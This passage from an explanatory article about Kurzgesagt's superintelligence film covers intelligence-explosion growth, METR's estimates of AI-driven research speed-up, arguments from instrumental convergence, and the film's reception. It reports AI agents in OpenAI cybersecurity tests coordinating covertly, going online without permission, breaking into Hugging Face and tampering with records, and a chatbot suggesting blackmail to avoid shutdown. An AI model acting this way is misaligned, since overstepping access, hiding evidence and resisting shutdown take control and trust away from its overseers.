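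Even so, such growth could be very fast. If every round doubled a system's ability and no round could take less than a month, its ability could grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord's result corrects the mathematics but offers little reassurance about the danger.

### AI research in 2026

When the film came out, nearly all of this was theory. There is now some direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

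According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

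*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check all the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers move faster.

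The other new evidence concerns research skill. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended problems in AI research to 20 AI models released between 2023 and 2026. They measured how much computing power each model needed to match the best attempt by human experts, 24 of whom took part across the study. A model that reached the same score with half the computing power counted as twice as good. By this measure, the best models' performance had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

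This matters for the computing bottleneck because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems. Choosing problems is a large part of research, and models seem weaker at it. Anthropic tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, while guessing would score about 50%.

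Together these results are good evidence for the first half of the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. They don't show that r is above 1. At Anthropic, people still direct the research and the company keeps adding computers, whereas a self-sustaining explosion would have to accelerate without more people or computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that, in general, rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

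The three curves in the table would be hard to tell apart early on. At t = 0.3, they stand at 1.32, 1.35 and 1.43, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but newer systems are probably getting close.

### Why would a superintelligence harm people?

An intelligence explosion would not be dangerous in itself if the resulting machine did what people wanted. Taylor moves from superintelligence to the possible end of civilization without explaining why the machine might not do what people wanted. The closest he comes is saying that humans are far more intelligent than squirrels and run the planet that squirrels live on.

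The comparison conveys what it would be like to depend on a much more capable being. But people clear forests and raise animals because they want land and meat, which a machine may not want. People also keep pets and protect endangered species, so the comparison doesn't show how a superintelligence would treat anyone.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the machine resembling humans. Its first part, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent. The second part, instrumental convergence, holds that some intermediate goals will usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Benthall's list of these from Bostrom's book includes self-preservation and acquiring resources.

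A system whose only goal is to design a better battery can't finish if someone switches it off, and it could finish sooner with more money, laboratories and computers. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and take resources, even if it doesn't hate people or want power for its own sake. This argument is much stronger than the one about squirrels, and Taylor could have made it in half a minute.

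The argument still relies on several assumptions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) outlines the case for danger and then looks for weaknesses in it. Her outline begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems would probably be "goal-directed". A system that designed batteries when asked, but had no lasting aim of its own, would have much less reason to protect itself. The argument also assumes that training would fail to give the system goals that people would find acceptable.

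Even a system with bad goals would need the means to pursue them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which challenges Taylor's line that intelligence is power. People, they argue, decide what an AI system can access, and can monitor and restrict it as they do other dangerous technology.

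AI companies, however, have adopted AI quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a laboratory while hospitals and factories were still learning to use older models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger about what would happen next, and Chan and colleagues concede that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

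Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu raise a different objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that predictions of extinction rest on analogies and thought experiments, and that nobody can test these predictions before it is too late. They would rather judge the risk by existing models, which mostly behave as their developers trained them to.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that developers can't specify or read off the goals of the AI systems they train, so good behavior today is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would behave. This reply may be right, but it partly concedes the objection, because it means that good behavior can count only slightly against the theory. Whether current systems behave badly is a fairer test, since the theory would look weaker if none did.

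Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents work on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. The agents improvised a message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Gaining access and hiding evidence are the kind of intermediate steps that Bostrom predicted. However, the agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and the incident doesn't show that they had any lasting goal of their own.

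Besides the OpenAI case, Chan and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behavior by AI agents during cybersecurity testing, and Anthropic's investigation of three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations.

Acting outside the limits of a test falls far short of ending civilization. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, and said those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

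## Who watched it, and how did researchers and sceptics respond?

The film did well by Kurzgesagt's standards, but not exceptionally. In about March 2025, seven months after its release, it had 8,259,225 views on YouTube, according to an unofficial mirror of the site. It ranked fifth of the ten Kurzgesagt films listed on the mirror's page. *The Last Human*, a film about humanity's future made with Open Philanthropy, led with 13.6 million views, but it had been online for more than two years. Films closer in age make a fairer comparison. *This Disease is Deadlier Than The Plague* had 9.1 million views after eight months, *Do You Have a Free Will?* had 5.5 million after nine, and a film about cannabis had passed 10 million in only four.

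A new YouTube channel soon matched the video's audience. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity in the effective altruism movement, launched AI in Context in 2025. The channel's first long film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatizes *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group. The charity had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the film had 8.9 million by December 2025. Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* on 10 March 2026 that it had recently passed 10 million.

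Kurzgesagt released its film to more than 20 million subscribers, while AI in Context had almost none. The charity behind AI in Context promoted its film in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, but that can't account for most of the views. The charity thinks the topic was probably a major factor, since a BBC World Service film about the same scenario also did unusually well. Films about superintelligence evidently had a large YouTube audience well beyond Kurzgesagt's followers.

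### What a view count doesn't measure

A view count does not show how many different people watched, how long they stayed or what they made of it. Viewers of the 80,000 Hours video *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* saw 29% of it on average. Its 8.9 million views add up to 1.4 million hours of watch time, or about nine and a half minutes per view. YouTube gives such figures only to a channel's owner, so outsiders don't know how many of Kurzgesagt's viewers reached the passage about the god in a box, near the end. 80,000 Hours has the figures for its own video, but says it has no good data on who watches or whether watching changes what they do.

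An earlier Kurzgesagt film, *The Last Human*, offers a clue to how viewers respond. In *Kurzgesagt* (2022), a discussion of the film on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called Bella reported that 3,134 people had clicked through from it to an 80,000 Hours article on longtermism. The film had 4.2 million views by then, so about one view in 1,300 led to a click. Only 85 of those people subscribed to the charity's newsletter. Very few viewers took even the easiest next step, though people can change their minds without clicking on anything.

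Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to get from views to value. They did not rank Kurzgesagt, but their method shows how much a view count leaves out:

adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three terms are scores. "Audience" is higher for viewers with more influence or relevant skills, "fidelity" measures how well a video gets across an important message, and "alignment" measures how far the scorer agrees with that message. Cost-effectiveness is the total divided by the money and time spent. The result can change a lot depending on the data used. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short videos about AI safety, objected that his score should be 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18, mostly because of disputed data on his costs and watch time.

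Abramovitch asked about fifty people to name the makers of AI safety videos they watched or liked best, and says they all named Robert Miles first. Miles was one of the Kurzgesagt film's reviewers. Three of the people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Yet Miles put his channel's total watch time at 773,130 hours, little more than half of what 80,000 Hours had for one film. His appearances on Computerphile would add a good deal to that. The people asked were already interested in AI safety, so they don't represent YouTube's audience, but their answers suggest that a small technical channel can do more to recruit researchers than a film with ten times its reach.

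Surveying viewers before and after they watch would measure persuasion more directly. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that tries to inform the public about such risks, told Abramovitch and Austin in a reply that his group does this for news articles and some YouTube videos. He reported that an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change lasted. The group was measuring its own work, and nobody appears to have run such a survey on the Kurzgesagt film.

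### What did researchers think of it?

No alignment researcher is on record with a verdict on the film, including Miles and Kokotajlo, whose feedback on the script was not an endorsement of the finished film. The film also doesn't seem to have prompted substantial discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety debate their ideas, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, where users had warmly received *The Last Human* and argued at length about the film on the collapse of civilization. One likely reason is that the 2024 film told these readers nothing they didn't already know.

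Reactions to 80,000 Hours' film show what such an audience looks for. About 97% of viewers who rated it gave it a thumbs-up, but commenters complained that it was too speculative, alarmist or credulous about language models. Matt Reardon, a critic the charity cites, objected that it didn't make an argument.

The charity 80,000 Hours came to a similar view. When it announced its third film, based on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it said that its first two had been "circling around the central message". It now wanted to go through at least one whole argument for fearing that people could lose control of AI. Kurzgesagt's film does not go through a whole argument either, and the charity's change of approach suggests that film-makers who take the danger seriously also see this as a weakness.

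The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. It cites no survey to support "most". The statement is compatible with the fears that researchers expressed to Grace and colleagues, because a person can think a disaster is possible in the long run without thinking it is imminent. Taylor doesn't call it imminent either.

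### The SciShow dispute

The fiercest criticism of Kurzgesagt's film came out of a quarrel over another film, SciShow's *We've Lost Control of AI*. SciShow, a science channel associated with the writer and presenter Hank Green, released it in late 2025 with sponsorship from ControlAI, a British AI safety non-profit. ControlAI had a clear reason to pay for a well-known channel's audience. According to the Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026, while the SciShow film had drawn 1.8 million.

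A software professional with experience going back to the 1980s responded with *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, a video criticizing SciShow, Kurzgesagt and the science presenter Kyle Hill. Its description lists *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* among the offending films. The critic accuses these channels of acting as "the PR arm for the AI industry" and of spreading the false beliefs that nobody can stop or regulate AI, that AI is unlike any earlier technology, and that it could kill everyone.

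The critic's charge that Kurzgesagt presents superintelligence as inevitable is partly fair. In the text under its film, Kurzgesagt says "we are about to create" humanity's last invention. But the critic puts the word "inevitable" in quotation marks, and it does not appear in the published narration.

The second charge is mainly against SciShow's comparison of AI with nuclear technology. According to the critic's references, scientists discovered fission in January 1939 and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years later, in August 1945. Neural networks took decades to become useful. This is good evidence against the claim that AI has always moved faster than nuclear weapons did, but it is a poor guide to the present pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that AI is now advancing much faster than it used to.

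The critic calls the extinction theory "unsupported nonsense". "Unsupported" describes the Kurzgesagt film better than the theory, and a viewer who knew only the film could reasonably dismiss the idea. But Bostrom and others have argued for the theory, and a critic needs to answer their arguments to show that it is nonsense.

One of the more specific complaints about SciShow is that Green quoted the 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but left out a later call for international "red lines" on AI. The critic names eleven Nobel laureates, among them the chemist Jennifer Doudna and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who signed the later call but not the 2023 statement. Their choice shows that people can want strict limits on AI for reasons other than extinction, though they may still accept the extinction argument, since people have many reasons for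 not signing a statement. The critic also objects that SciShow described a safety test of Anthropic's Claude in which the company had switched off the model's safeguards. Researchers do this to find out what a model can do, but viewers need to be told, or they may think the public version behaves the same way.

### Does the money explain the message?

The critic spends about six minutes on who is behind these films and only two and a half on whether AI could kill everyone. SciShow's sponsor is clear, but the link is weaker for Kurzgesagt because ControlAI had no visible part in its film. The relevant connection is the studio's earlier contracts with Open Philanthropy.

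Safety groups pay for films to spread their views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media program and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it, the Inquirer reports. A separate eight-week fellowship in California required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, a subject that could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. But a creator can take the money without sharing the funder's views. Green told the newspaper that he wanted to show his audience a range of views and that he leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

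It is harder to believe that the films serve the AI industry as a whole. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump attack AI safety campaigners as "doomers", and David Sacks, formerly the White House's head of AI policy, blames the campaigners for turning consumers against AI. Companies would be unlikely to back attacks on their own advertising. Kokotajlo himself has voiced a narrower version of the suspicion that deserves more attention, telling the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them.

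Alarm also attracts viewers on YouTube, whoever funds the video. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel called Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Kurzgesagt depends on its audience's attention, so it has a reason to choose a title like "Humanity's Final Invention?" without any prompting from donors.

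### Do such films distract from present harms?

The critic mainly worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. The references cover disinformation, job losses, police surveillance, and lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves. These are serious matters, and Taylor leaves most of them out.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the journal PNAS. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. They then rated how much various risks concerned them. Headlines about catastrophe made people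 more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in every case.

The Inquirer cites supporting research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety. Even after years of warnings about extinction, the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

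However, participants in these experiments read a few headlines, which takes seconds, while the film builds its case over nearly 17 minutes with animation, music and a narrator whom many viewers have trusted for years. The film could have a stronger effect on people's fear of superintelligence, and perhaps on their other concerns too. The experiments also measured what people said just after reading, and any effect may fade within days.

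A bigger limitation is that survey respondents can rate every risk as serious, whereas legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that money flowing to the opposing camps has polarized the field. She said politicians now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence that viewers can worry about more than one risk at once, but it doesn't show whether governments can address more than one.

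### What did Kurzgesagt do next?

Taylor had promised more films about possible futures with AI, but the studio did not turn the subject into a regular series. The first eight films of 2025 listed in epguides.tv's *Kurzgesagt* cover other subjects, such as aliens, fentanyl and South Korea's falling population. Streamline's *Kurzgesagt* lists nine releases from January to mid-June 2026, and none is about the future of AI either.

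One of the nine is still relevant to the complaints about the AI film. In May 2026 Kurzgesagt released a longer version of a film about the weight-loss drug Ozempic. The studio said the original had contained no wrong information but that its "framing was not good enough". By that standard, a film can need correcting even if its facts are right.

Kurzgesagt returned to AI with *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, a complaint about the AI that already exists. The video was released on 7 October 2025, according to TheTVDB's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* (2025). "Slop" commonly means cheap, mass-produced AI content. A machine-made summary, WordSpike's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel* (2025), describes a test in which the studio used AI tools to research brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine as stars do. More than 80% of the information was solid. The rest was invented or exaggerated to make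 the subject more exciting, and some of the sources were themselves AI-written articles.

Kurzgesagt feared that such errors would compound. A video would repeat an invented fact and gain views, which would make it look credible, and the next AI system would treat it as a source. The studio said it spends about 100 hours checking and sourcing each film, work that a channel run by AI can skip. According to WordSpike, the narrator calls current AI "a very complex hammer" that doesn't understand what it is doing. This is compatible with the description of a god in a box, which refers to a machine that nobody has built.

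The studio returned to the subject in late 2026, after people had uploaded AI-made imitations of its films. Kottke (2026), in *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation*, quotes its response at length. Kurzgesagt argues that beginners in any art can recognize good work before they can produce it. The gap is painful, but artists improve by working through it, and generative AI tempts them to skip that work.

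These two films weaken the charge that Kurzgesagt directs its audience away from present harms, but they mostly cover damage to knowledge, creative work and the studio's own business. They largely omit the suicides, surveillance and job losses on the critic's list.
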